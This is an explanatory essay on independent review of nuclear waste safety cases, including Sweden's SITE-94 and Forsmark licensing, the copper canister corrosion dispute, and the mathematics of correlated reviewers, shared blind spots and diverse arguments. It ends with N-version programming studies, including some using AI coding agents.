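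Sweden's nuclear inspectorate, SKI, reinterpreted borehole tests from Äspö, an island on the Baltic coast where the waste company SKB built an underground laboratory. In these tests, engineers seal off a length of borehole, pump water in or out and measure how the pressure changes. To calculate the rock's hydraulic conductivity, which is how easily water moves through it, they have to assume a shape for the flow, for example that water spreads out evenly in a flat layer. SKB had used classical interpretations, while SKI used a more general model of the flow. According to SKI's *Deep Repository Performance Assessment Project* (1997), the two sets of conductivities differed by several orders of magnitude, and the general model gave the higher values. Anyone who saw only SKB's figures would probably have taken them for measurements. The comparison showed how much the values depended on interpretation,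 but not which set was right.

### Project-90 and SITE-94

SKI made this comparison during SITE-94, the second of two performance assessments it carried out to prepare for SKB's licence application. The first, Project-90, appeared in 1991 and drew attention to how long the canisters would last. In SITE-94, which began in 1992, SKI assessed a small hypothetical repository about 500 metres beneath Äspö. Nobody intended to bury waste there, but SKB had investigated the island thoroughly and gave SKI its data. SKI used only what SKB had learned from the surface and from boreholes between 1986 and 1990, because a developer choosing a site would have similar information. SKI's Swedish summary, *SITE-94*, mentions that British and American regulators also carried out their own assessments.

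SKI's geologists identified 52 fracture zones and compared their map with two others, one by SKB and one by SKN, a former government board for spent fuel. The main structures matched. SKI's map contained many more fractures because its team had used three-dimensional visualisation more. The other differences came from terminology and method, especially how each team extended fractures beyond where they had been observed.

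SKI thought that close agreement between such maps would justify high confidence in the basic model. Agreement is reasonable evidence against errors of interpretation, but weaker evidence against gaps in the data. SKI found that the boreholes were much better at detecting fractures with some orientations than with others, and a fracture they missed could easily be absent from every map.

SKI had deliberately kept the groundwater data out of the map-making, so it could check whether the places where water entered the boreholes lay on the mapped structures. It found that 54 per cent did not. Comparing the three maps with each other would not have revealed this.

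The exercise also showed how much could depend on one design rule. Engineers leave a gap, called a respect distance, between the waste and large fracture zones. About 380 canisters would fit beneath Äspö with no gap, but only 160 with a gap of 10 metres. SKB's 1983 study had suggested 100 metres, which would have ruled out the site. SKI acknowledged that such distances were arbitrary and wanted a better basis for them. A reviewer reading the 1983 study could have asked where the 100 metres came from, but would have had more trouble seeing that the answer might determine whether a site could be used.

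SITE-94 gave SKI several other questions to put to SKB. SKI's staff had learned which records were hard to use, such as those with inconsistent rock names or poor information about positions. They had modelled groundwater flow both through separate fractures and through continuous rock, and could not tell from the data which model was right. They had also noticed that the sorption values for the bentonite clay came from loosened material, and that the values for intact clay might be up to a hundred times lower. The problem with crushed rock at Forsmark was similar but smaller.

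To keep track of its judgements, the team drew a diagram of 161 features, events and processes, with 668 links between them, and assigned each to a group of specialists called a clearing house. Wilmot and Galson explain that the clearing houses made the judgements that no computer model could make. SKI thought other experts should use the diagram to rate the importance of each process again, to see whether the results depended on who did the rating.

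SITE-94 was only partly independent. SKI wanted raw data for its geological map, but most of the data in the database had already been processed. It compiled its list of processes from all the international lists it could find, and took the design of the canister and clay largely as given. SKI found no reason to change the government's earlier conclusion that safe disposal was feasible in Sweden. A team from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency then peer reviewed the work in *The SKI SITE-94 Project*.

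### Why convergence is weak evidence

Re-analysis is most informative before the teams compare their work. In the 1980s the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra ran a series of reliability benchmark exercises in which teams from several countries analysed the same nuclear plant systems. In the first exercise, each team estimated how likely a safety system was to fail. The initial estimates varied widely because the teams had modelled the system differently and chosen different failure data. The estimates came much closer together once the teams had compared their work and adopted a common model and data.

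When teams adopt the same model and data, their estimates can converge without becoming more accurate. Suppose three teams put the chance of failure at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, then agree on one model and one set of data and all calculate 1 in 1,000. If nobody has made a new observation of the system, the range has narrowed mostly because the teams chose to use the same inputs, and the true figure could still be 1 in 50.

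Discussion can improve an estimate, for example when one team points out that another has forgotten a valve. But a regulator can only tell a correction from a compromise if the teams record what they changed and why, as specialists in an elicitation do. The spread of the original estimates is also useful as a rough minimum for the uncertainty, because it shows how far competent people can differ when they work alone.

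The American nuclear weapons laboratories also review each other's work. Los Alamos and Livermore both design the nuclear parts of warheads, but the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, so they cannot settle a disagreement with a test explosion. In 2015 a National Academies committee assessed this arrangement in *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories*. The committee was broadly satisfied with the peer review, but worried that the laboratories had too few chances to compete on a complete design. It recommended competitions that would go as far as building a prototype and testing it without a nuclear explosion. Designing a rival warhead forces a team to make choices that it might not notice when reviewing another team's design. But both laboratories would still rely on the same archive of past explosive tests, which neither can add to.

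### Repeating the licence calculations

By the time SKB applied in 2011 to build its repository at Forsmark, the Radiation Safety Authority (SSM) had taken over from SKI. *SSM's Evaluation of the Long-Term Safety of the Proposed Repository* (Strömberg and Dverstorp, 2014), written by two SSM staff, describes the review. SSM engaged about 30 outside experts or organisations, who supplied almost half of its reviewing capacity. The experts first tried to reproduce SKB's calculations, then changed the assumptions to see which ones mattered for safety. SSM also sent SKB about 60 requests for more information, a few of which called for new research on the copper canister.

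SSM had to choose its experts by public tender, with strict rules on impartiality. This brought in people with new ideas who had never worked for the authority. But the process was slow, the fixed deadlines may have deterred some good candidates, and SSM had less contact with its experts about technical details while they worked.

Reproducing a calculation and changing its assumptions test different things. SSM and SKB each calculated the radiation dose to people living near the repository if all 6,000 canisters had already failed when it closed. Their results agreed closely, with a peak of around 1 millisievert a year, similar to natural background radiation. This is good evidence that neither side had made a serious error in its arithmetic or software, but much weaker evidence that the inputs were right. SSM's Strömberg, Calota and colleagues acknowledge in *Assessment of canister degradation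 for the encapsulation of spent nuclear fuel* (2023) that such reproductions have limited value without a review of the data and assumptions.

The result also has a limited meaning for compliance. SSM's rules allow an annual risk of harm of one in a million, and convert dose to risk at 7.3 per cent per sievert:

0.001 × 0.073 = 0.000073

This is about 73 times the limit. If all the canisters failed at once, the clay and rock might prevent a disaster, but the repository would still break the rules, so SKB needed the copper to last.

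### The dispute over copper

Each canister has a copper shell 5 centimetres thick around a cast-iron insert. Copper reacts readily with oxygen, but minerals in the rock and clay should use up the oxygen soon after the repository closes. According to standard chemistry, copper can also react with water alone, producing copper oxide and hydrogen:

2Cu + H₂O → Cu₂O + H₂

The reaction stops when the hydrogen reaches a pressure of about a billionth of a bar, which is so low that hardly any copper corrodes.

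Gunnar Hultquist, who led much of the dissenting research, and Peter Szakálos challenged this conclusion. In 2007 they and a colleague used hydrogen measurements to argue that copper in oxygen-free water could keep reacting until the pressure reached about a thousandth of a bar, a million times higher. They proposed that the reaction formed a different copper compound. In a repository, hydrogen would slowly drift away through the clay and the reaction would replace it, so a higher stopping pressure would mean faster corrosion. In a 2019 report that SSM commissioned, Szakálos and another corrosion researcher, Christofer Leygraf, argued that the canisters could fail several orders of magnitude sooner than SKB expected.

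The hydrogen measurements were the critics' most direct evidence for this reaction, but other researchers could not confirm the explanation. Strömberg and colleagues report that nobody has isolated and identified the proposed compound, despite several attempts. OKDiario's *Finland buried nuclear waste in copper canisters 430 meters underground* describes an Uppsala University experiment that kept copper in pure, oxygen-free water for months and found neither hydrogen from corrosion nor oxidised copper. SSM also made an argument that does not depend on which laboratory was right. It argued that the mechanism would do little damage even if it existed, because hydrogen moves so slowly through the clay and rock.

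The two sides also disagreed about the LOT experiment at Äspö, in which SKB buried heated packages of clay and copper and recovered some of them after 20 years. The critics attributed the corrosion on the copper to its reaction with oxygen-free water. SSM replied that the copper had corroded about as much as copper recovered after only a few years, and that the corrosion products were the kind oxygen produces. If copper had been reacting steadily with water, the samples buried for 20 years should have been much more corroded. This is probably SSM's best evidence from realistic conditions, though 20 years is a tiny part of the 100,000 years for which the main risk limit applies.

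### Where the critics had more success

The critics had a stronger case when they questioned whether corrosion would spread evenly. Both sides agree that sulphide in groundwater corrodes copper. SKB assumed in its application that the layer of copper sulphide formed by this reaction would be porous, so corrosion would slowly wear away the whole surface. If the layer is dense, it protects most of the surface, but corrosion can concentrate where the layer breaks and create a pit or crack.

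SKB later found that a denser layer could form at high sulphide levels. An experiment commissioned by SSM found that one could also form on pure copper at lower sulphide levels. Pits appeared on pure copper but not on the canister copper, which contains a little phosphorus, and the researchers did not know why. Independent experiments thus helped to show that SKB's original assumption was too simple.

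SSM still thought the consequences would be small. Pits in copper are typically 4 to 25 times as deep as the average corrosion, but while the clay stays intact, so little sulphide reaches the canister that even a factor of 25 would not matter much. SSM also did a harsher calculation, which assumed that the clay had eroded around every canister and that all the groundwater contained a high level of sulphide, and only a handful of the 6,000 canisters failed within a million years. This result is reassuring about general corrosion by sulphide, but it is not evidence against a critic's claim that the canisters will fail in some other way.

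Stress corrosion, in which chemical attack and tension together crack a metal, is harder to dismiss. Experimenters had seen nothing resembling a crack at sulphide concentrations below 1 millimole per litre, which is roughly a hundred times the highest level in SSM's range for groundwater at the site. But Strömberg and colleagues concede that it is difficult to say how much sulphide would cause serious damage, so they cannot rule out stress corrosion just by calculating how much reaches the metal. They recommend avoiding clay with a lot of organic matter, which microbes could use to make sulphide.

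Critics also worried that radiation or hydrogen might make the copper brittle. The additional radiation tests used pure copper, and SSM recommended repeating them with the material SKB planned to use. The website nonuclear.se, which is critical of the project, points out that SKB had not tested corrosion on a canister containing spent fuel. That would be the most realistic test available, but it could not run long enough to settle the question.

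### One body of evidence and two opinions

SSM and the Land and Environment Court, which examined the application under a separate environmental law, gave the government their opinions on 23 January 2018. SSM endorsed the application. The court approved the site, the clay and the environmental impact assessment, but considered the repository permissible only if SKB provided further evidence about the canister.

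The court did not try to redo the chemistry. Its opinion, Land and Environment Court (2018) in an unofficial translation, explains that it listed the uncertainties raised by all the parties, including SKB's opponents, and compared them with those that SKB had included in its safety analysis. It then asked whether the missing ones were large enough to affect compliance. Those concerning the rock were minor. But it found five significant uncertainties about the canister:

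- corrosion in oxygen-free water
- pitting caused by sulphide
- stress corrosion caused by sulphide
- hydrogen embrittlement
- the effect of radiation on the last three

The court also mentioned the "sauna effect", in which water evaporating near the hot canisters may leave salt behind and worsen the pitting and cracking.

People who cannot judge the science themselves can usefully check a safety analysis for doubts it has left out, as the Swedish court could. In the argument over the Large Hadron Collider, Johnson suggested that judges look for signs of bias among the experts instead. The weakness of checking for omitted doubts is that someone still has to decide which ones are serious, and a determined opponent can always raise more.

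The court and SSM disagreed partly for legal reasons. The court placed the burden of proof on SKB and refused to count research that SKB would do after the decision. SSM saw the decision as one step in a longer process, and judged that SKB had the potential to meet its requirements. But the court also took the critics' evidence more seriously than SSM did. MKG, a nuclear waste group set up by Swedish environmental organisations, wrote that many people at SSM appeared to disagree with its official position, although SSM had told the court it was united. If so, the court would have benefited from signed minority statements like those that NUREG-1297 allows.

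SKB's managing director, Eva Halldén, acknowledged in the press release *The Land and Environment Court's statement in the environmental licensing process* that the company had not been able to fully answer the court's questions about the canister. But SKB's safety analyst Allan Hedin said in the company's *Further documentation will provide clearer answers regarding the copper canister* that SKB still believed corrosion would not threaten long-term safety.

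### From the court's opinion to 2026

The government let SKB supply more evidence, which it did in 2019. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM) thought the new material strengthened its earlier position, according to its *Final repository for radioactive waste and spent nuclear fuel*. In 2021 the government consulted again about the LOT results and two new studies of the copper and iron. SSM replied that none of these changed its assessment. On 27 January 2022 the government approved the repository, on condition that SSM review each further step before the facility goes into routine operation.

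The environmental court granted its permit in October 2024, and SKB broke ground in January 2025. According to Östhammar Municipality's *Aktuellt i slutförvarsfrågan* (2026), SKB had not started excavating the rock for the repository by June 2026 because SSM had not yet approved its updated safety report. SKB expected to start burying waste about ten years after that approval. The dispute has continued, and taz's *Endlagersuche in Skandinavien* reports that some corrosion experts fear leaks after as little as 100 years.

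Finland is further ahead with the same kind of canister. Its regulator, STUK, supported an operating licence in August 2026, and World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that the waste company Posiva received it in October, the first such licence in the world. STUK's *Säteilyturvakeskus puoltaa käyttölupaa käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoituslaitokselle* (2026) puts the work by STUK and its outside experts at more than 250 person-years since 2000. This second approval deserves some weight because it came from a different authority, but it is not a fully separate test of the copper, since both countries rely on the same basic design and much of the same research.

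On the published evidence, SSM has the better case about the reaction with oxygen-free water, though its case on stress corrosion and the effects of radiation is less complete. The government's approval did not settle those questions, but SKB has time to do more experiments before it buries the first canister.

### What rival teams still share

Re-analysis can expose a hidden choice only if the second team is free to choose differently. Even then, the team usually depends on the developer for data. SKB, the Swedish developer, drilled the boreholes at Äspö and Forsmark, decided where to put them and ran most of the tests. A regulator can reinterpret the results but cannot make up for measurements that nobody took. Using separate software protects against programming errors, but both programs may solve the same equations and leave out the same process.

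Rival teams also draw on a small group of people. Joel Geier, for example, reinterpreted the borehole tests for SITE-94, and about 20 years later he assessed the flow of water to the canisters for SSM's licensing review. His experience must have made him a better critic of SKB's models, but two of the regulator's checks therefore relied partly on one person's training and habits. The more closely the errors in the two checks are correlated, the less reassurance their agreement gives.

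Outside critics are more likely to reject an assumption that the developer and regulator share. Hultquist and Szakálos questioned the stability of copper, on which SKB's design depended. They were probably wrong about copper's reaction with water, but the argument led to new experiments, a court's list of missing uncertainties and a more careful account of how sulphide corrodes copper. A regulator can get more of this benefit by doing as SSM did in 2019, when it paid its critics to write down their case and had other consultants model the canisters separately.

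## What agreement among reviewers is worth mathematically

Agreement between two checks still has some value when they share some of their errors, and a short calculation can estimate how much. Suppose *n* chemists each estimate the same Kd on a logarithmic scale. Each estimate is the true value plus an error with mean zero and variance σ². The correlation ρ between any two chemists' errors is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical.

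If an analyst averages the estimates, the variance of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by *n*². There are *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ², so:

variance of the average = σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*

The average of *k* chemists with unrelated errors has a variance of σ²/*k*. The two variances are equal when:

*k* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

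This *k* is the effective number of reviewers, the number of fully independent reviewers who would give as much information as the correlated group. The formula comes from Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), which found that the upper bounds on information from such sources tend to be "remarkably low".

| Correlation between errors | 2 reviewers | 5 reviewers | 10 reviewers | Unlimited reviewers |
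|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten reviewers are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two. For a correlation of ρ, the limit is 1/ρ. Each reviewer's error has a shared part, with variance ρσ², and a private part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging shrinks the private part but not the shared part. If one chemist's Kd is typically wrong by a factor of 10, the average of ten independent chemists is typically wrong by a factor of about 2. With a correlation of 0.5, the factor is about 5.5.

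The formula also helps in choosing between competent reviewers and independent ones. Adding a sixth reviewer to five whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 raises the effective number from 1.67 to 1.71. Adding an equally precise outsider whose errors are unrelated to theirs would raise it to 2.67, because information from unrelated sources adds up. Even an outsider whose errors were typically four times as large would add slightly more than the sixth reviewer, if the analyst gave the outsider's estimate a suitably small weight. NUREG-1297 makes competence the primary consideration, which seems right for the first few members of a panel but less so for the last.

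### How correlated experts are

Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, looked for such correlations in 28 expert panels that Delft University of Technology had run. The panels had answered calibration questions, so Kallen and Cooke could see how often the experts' middle estimates fell on the same side of the truth.

They give average correlations for two panels. For eight experts on the dispersion of radioactive material, the average was 0.55, which makes the panel worth about 1.7 independent experts. All eight erred on the same side on 10 of the 23 questions. If experts with the same individual tendencies had erred independently, we would expect this on fewer than one question. The other panel was five investment managers who forecast office rents in Dutch cities. Their average correlation was 0.32, so by the formula they were worth about 2.2 independent experts,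 more than the panel of eight.

These effective numbers are rough, because recording only "above" or "below" discards the size of each error. If the errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, a correlation of 0.55 between their directions would imply a correlation of about 0.76 between the errors themselves. The eight experts would then be worth only 1.3 independent experts.

Kallen and Cooke could reject independence in about half of the panels, which they thought was less dependence than many people would have expected. But the result depended heavily on the number of questions with known answers. By their table, none of the 11 panels with 12 or fewer such questions failed the test for independence, while 12 of the 15 with more did. Many of the panels with few questions probably had too little data to reveal a correlation. The real estate managers passed the test, so their 0.32 could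 be due to chance.

Other studies report higher correlations, but between experts' judgements rather than their errors. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, describe 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine whose forecasts of annual page sales had an average correlation of 0.60. They also cite studies with correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economics and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Competent people's judgements agree partly because they are right. Suppose two chemists estimate Kd for many elements, and the variance of the true values is four times the variance of each chemist's errors. Their estimates will have a correlation of 0.8 even if their errors are unrelated. Putting 0.8 into the formula would then greatly understate what the second chemist adds.

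Broomell and Budescu are more useful on the causes of correlation. In their model, each expert takes a weighted average of several pieces of evidence and adds some random error. The correlation between experts depends mostly on how closely the pieces of evidence are related, and much less on whether the experts weigh them alike. They tested this with 16 baseball enthusiasts, who judged the value of players from four or five statistics. The judgements had a correlation of 0.88 in the group whose statistics were most closely related (an average correlation of 0.74) and 0.61 in the group whose statistics were least related (0.27).

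This suggests that a panel organiser should consider what the reviewers read as well as who they are. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, recommended either training experts to form relatively independent opinions or allowing for the dependence when combining them. Giving one reviewer a separate source of data, such as measurements on intact drill core, would be a cheap way to make the reviewers' opinions more independent.

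None of these correlations captures an error that is the same on every question. If all the experts always guess too low, their answers to the above-or-below question never vary, so no correlation can be calculated. The formula assumes that errors average zero, and a fixed, shared bias breaks this assumption without affecting the measured ρ.

### Finding flaws instead of estimating values

Most peer reviewers spend their time looking for mistakes, not estimating a number, so they need a different model. Suppose a share *b* of serious flaws is invisible to everyone on the panel, because all the members accept the same mistaken assumption. Each reviewer finds any other flaw with probability *p*, independently of the rest. The chance that *n* reviewers all miss a given flaw is then:

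*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *b* = 0.1, *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 5, this is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.031, or 12.8 per cent. Without any shared blindness it would be 3.1 per cent.

A regulator wants to know how likely a safety case is to contain a flaw after the panel has found nothing. If 100 of 1,000 safety cases contain one serious flaw each, five reviewers with the shared blindness would miss about 13 of the 100 flawed cases. Assuming the 900 sound cases always pass, 913 cases would receive clean reviews, and 13 of those, or 1.4 per cent, would be flawed. The table gives the same calculation for other panels.

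| Reviewers | Flaws missed, *b* = 0 | Flaws missed, *b* = 0.1 | Chance of a flaw after a clean review, *b* = 0 | Chance of a flaw after a clean review, *b* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 25% | 32.5% | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 12.8% | 0.35% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10.1% | 0.01% | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 10% | 0% | 1.1% |

Shared blindness hardly matters with one or two reviewers, because they miss many ordinary flaws anyway. It becomes the main problem once a panel is large enough to catch the ordinary flaws. Doubling the panel from five to ten only reduces the remaining chance of a flaw from 1.4 to 1.1 per cent. Keeping five reviewers but choosing them so that *b* falls from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces it to 0.9 per cent, which is lower than any number of reviewers could achieve with *b* at 0.1.

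Nobody can measure *b* from a panel's own findings, because by definition the panel never sees these flaws. The estimate has to come from cases where something outside the review, such as an accident or a later discovery, revealed what the reviewers had missed.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody reported

Reviewers' findings do give some information about what remains. Suppose two reviewers work separately on the same safety case. One finds 10 flaws, the other finds 8, and 4 flaws appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 4 of the first reviewer's 10, or 40 per cent. If that reviewer was equally good at finding all the other flaws, 8 is about 40 per cent of the total:

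10 × 8 / 4 = 20

The two lists contain 14 different flaws, so about 6 are still undiscovered. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking a first catch and counting the marked fish in a second.

The estimate of 20 is imprecise because the numbers are so small. With one fewer flaw in common it would have been 27, and with one more it would have been 16. It also tends to be too low, partly because it leaves out flaws that neither reviewer could see. If the safety case contained five such flaws in addition to the 20, the true total would be 25, but the reviewers' lists and the estimate would stay the same.

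The estimate is also too low when some flaws are harder to find than others, the extreme case being a flaw that no reviewer can find. Take ten easy flaws that each reviewer finds 80 per cent of the time, and ten hard ones that each finds 10 per cent of the time. On average, two reviewers find 9 flaws each, with 6.5 on both lists, so the estimate is 9 × 9 / 6.5, or about 12 flaws instead of 20. The lists overlap so much because both reviewers find most of the easy flaws, which makes it look as though few flaws are left.

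The estimate can also be too high. If a chemist and a structural engineer each check only their own subject, they may find none of the same flaws, and the formula then gives an infinite number of flaws. The method therefore works only for parts of a safety case that both reviewers examined. Even there, a low estimate is a poor reason to stop looking, although a high one is a good reason to continue.

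### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

So far a flaw has been something to count. Its effect on the risk can be much larger than the risk the safety case reports. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that when experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they give the probability on the condition that their argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

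P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the probability of the catastrophe, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe happened, a flaw in the argument would be by far the most likely explanation.

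Ord and colleagues use error rates in other kinds of careful work to judge the chance of a flaw in an argument. A statistical model of biomedical journals estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital studies imply that 1 to 2 per cent of the drug doses staff give are wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. These rates do not apply directly to a safety case, because most rounding errors do not change a conclusion and a safety case gets more checking than a drug chart. Even so, the rates make it hard to believe that a long argument has only one chance in a million of being wrong.

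An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. A calculation error caused the loss of a Mars probe in 1999, when one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test made a model error. They understood the physics but left out the reactions of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons when they had predicted 4 to 8. Errors of theory are the hardest to catch. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, and no reviewer of the time could have told him about heat from radioactive decay, because nobody had discovered it yet.

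Small chances of error also add up. One analysis behind the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider used about 30 steps to calculate an upper limit of 2 in a billion per year on the risk from strangelets. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of failing, which is more than a million times that limit.

Ord and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it, and there are 6.5 billion people on Earth, the chance of destroying the planet must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound, the chance of disaster given an unsound argument must be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without further argument, and concluded that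 the safety report should not be treated as the final assessment of the LHC's safety.

### Why a failed argument need not mean danger

A physicist could reply that 0.15 per cent is much too high. An engineer who finds an arithmetic slip in the calculations for a bridge does not conclude that the bridge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing. If the argument fails, the reader returns to roughly the estimate they would have made without it, which might already have been extremely low. Suppose the reader would have put the risk at one in a million before reading the one-in-a-billion report. If the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the total risk is about two in a billion, so the report's figure doubles instead of rising a thousandfold.

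The history of the heavy-ion collider gives this reply some support. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in its safety argument, of the kind Ord and colleagues would have warned about. The argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence but ignored that people can exist only on planets that have survived. But when Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the flaw, the estimated limit on the risk was less than one in a trillion per year, far below the earlier figure.

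Ord and colleagues acknowledge that the chance of disaster given a failed argument is the hardest term to estimate. They also answer the objection that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of a way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous, and the two risks cancel out. Physicists had, however, described specific ways a collider might cause disaster. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that the whole approach is mistaken, the remaining 10 per cent chance that it is right raises the risk estimate from one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

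The disagreement therefore comes down to what someone should believe about the hazard before seeing the safety argument. For the LHC, that is very hard to say. A waste repository is an easier case, because the probabilities are less extreme and engineers know many ways for a barrier to fail. The American rule allows less than 1 chance in 1,000 of releasing more than ten times the listed quantities. Take a made-up performance assessment that calculates 1 in 10,000, and suppose that a serious flaw in it would raise the true chance to 1 in 10. The probability of a flaw can come from the model of five reviewers above:

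| Reviewers who found nothing | Chance of a flaw | Total chance of a large release |
|---|---|---|
| Five, no shared blindness | 0.35% | About 1 in 2,200 |
| Five, *b* = 0.1 | 1.4% | About 1 in 670 |
| Unlimited, *b* = 0.1 | 1.1% | About 1 in 830 |

The total is above the limit for panels with shared blindness, however many reviewers they have. The figures are only illustrative, but they show why making the assessment's own calculation more precise can be a poor use of effort. Reducing the calculated 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million would hardly change the last column for those panels.

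### Programs that fail together

Supporting a claim with a second argument can reduce the chance of being misled. If the two arguments fail independently, both fail together much less often than either does alone. Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano's work on black holes for using several arguments. Giddings and Mangano first argued that any black holes would decay, then that stable ones would keep their electric charge, which would let the Earth stop those made by cosmic rays, and only then relied on the survival of dense stars. If each of three independent arguments has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a million.

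Independence is the important assumption, and software engineers have tested it directly. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer most of the programs give. The Airbus A310's slat and flap control system already used two separately written programs when Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

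Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from the same specification for part of an anti-missile system. They were not allowed to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before being run on a million more. Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

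About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and many of the shared failures came from similar mistakes. For example, a program can decide whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The specification was clear on both points. The student with the most experience of real-time programming made several of the shared mistakes.

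The students worked independently by any normal definition, and at different universities. They still made the same mistakes because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. The same is likely true of reviewers. Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small program and might not apply to others. They concluded that N-version programming can be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

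*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. The agents produced 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, against 115 expected. When three programs voted, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, but more than half of the original average came from a single program that failed 10,469 times, and the other two members of a group could usually outvote it. The 95th percentile barely moved, from 429 failures to 419. Voting did not remove a geometrical mistake that many of the programs shared, which was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them.

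Using different sources helps somewhat. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs written by 12 language models on 224 problems. Groups of three or five programs achieved 43 or 44 per cent of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have given. The figure was below 30 per cent when all the programs came from the same model. Changing the programming language or the wording of the instructions mattered much less than changing the model.

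### Two arguments for one claim

Two arguments for a safety claim can be of quite different kinds, whereas two programs do the same job, so the arguments might be expected to share fewer errors. Bloomfield and Littlewood, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, examined whether the idea behind diverse software could apply to arguments. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, then worked through an example in detail.

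The claim is that a safety system fails fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the times it is needed. One "leg" of the argument is testing, in which the system handles 4,602 cases without a failure. The other is a mathematical proof that the system meets its specification. The tests are misleading if the oracle, which decides whether each result is correct, is wrong, and the proof is misleading if the specification is wrong. These doubts are probably related, since someone who misunderstood the problem when writing the specification may have built the same misunderstanding into the oracle.

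Littlewood and Wright calculated how much doubt experts with different starting beliefs should still have about the claim. The table gives some of their results.

| Chance that the specification is right | Chance that the oracle is right | Doubt after proof only | Doubt after testing only | Doubt after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 12% | 12% | 4.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 12% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
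| 60% | 60% | 18% | 14% | 12% |
| 40% | 40% | 23% | 20% | 19% |

The first row is their example of a considerable benefit, though it leaves more doubt than the 1.4 per cent that multiplying the two doubts would give. It also depends on the unusual belief that the two doubts are negatively related. They describe the doubts as positively related, but their printed probabilities give only a 10 per cent chance that the specification and the oracle are both wrong, less than the 17.5 per cent that independence would imply. If that chance is 25 per cent instead, their formula leaves about 9 per cent doubt after both legs. In the other three rows the doubts are positively related, and the second leg adds little to testing alone.

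A second favourable argument can even reduce confidence. In one of their examples, an expert starts 80 per cent confident in the claim. Successful tests alone would raise this to 99.96 per cent and a successful proof alone to 96.6 per cent, but both together raise it only to 96.7 per cent. So an expert who has seen the tests succeed should become less confident on hearing that the proof also succeeded.

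This happens because the proof was unlikely to succeed. The expert thought there was only about a 1 per cent chance that the system was perfect, and an imperfect system would almost always fail a proof against a correct specification. Littlewood and Wright cautiously assume that any system would pass against a wrong specification. A successful proof is therefore evidence that the specification is wrong, raising the chance of this from about 0.03 per cent to almost 4 per cent. In this example, a wrong specification usually comes with a wrong oracle, so the clean test results are now weaker evidence too.

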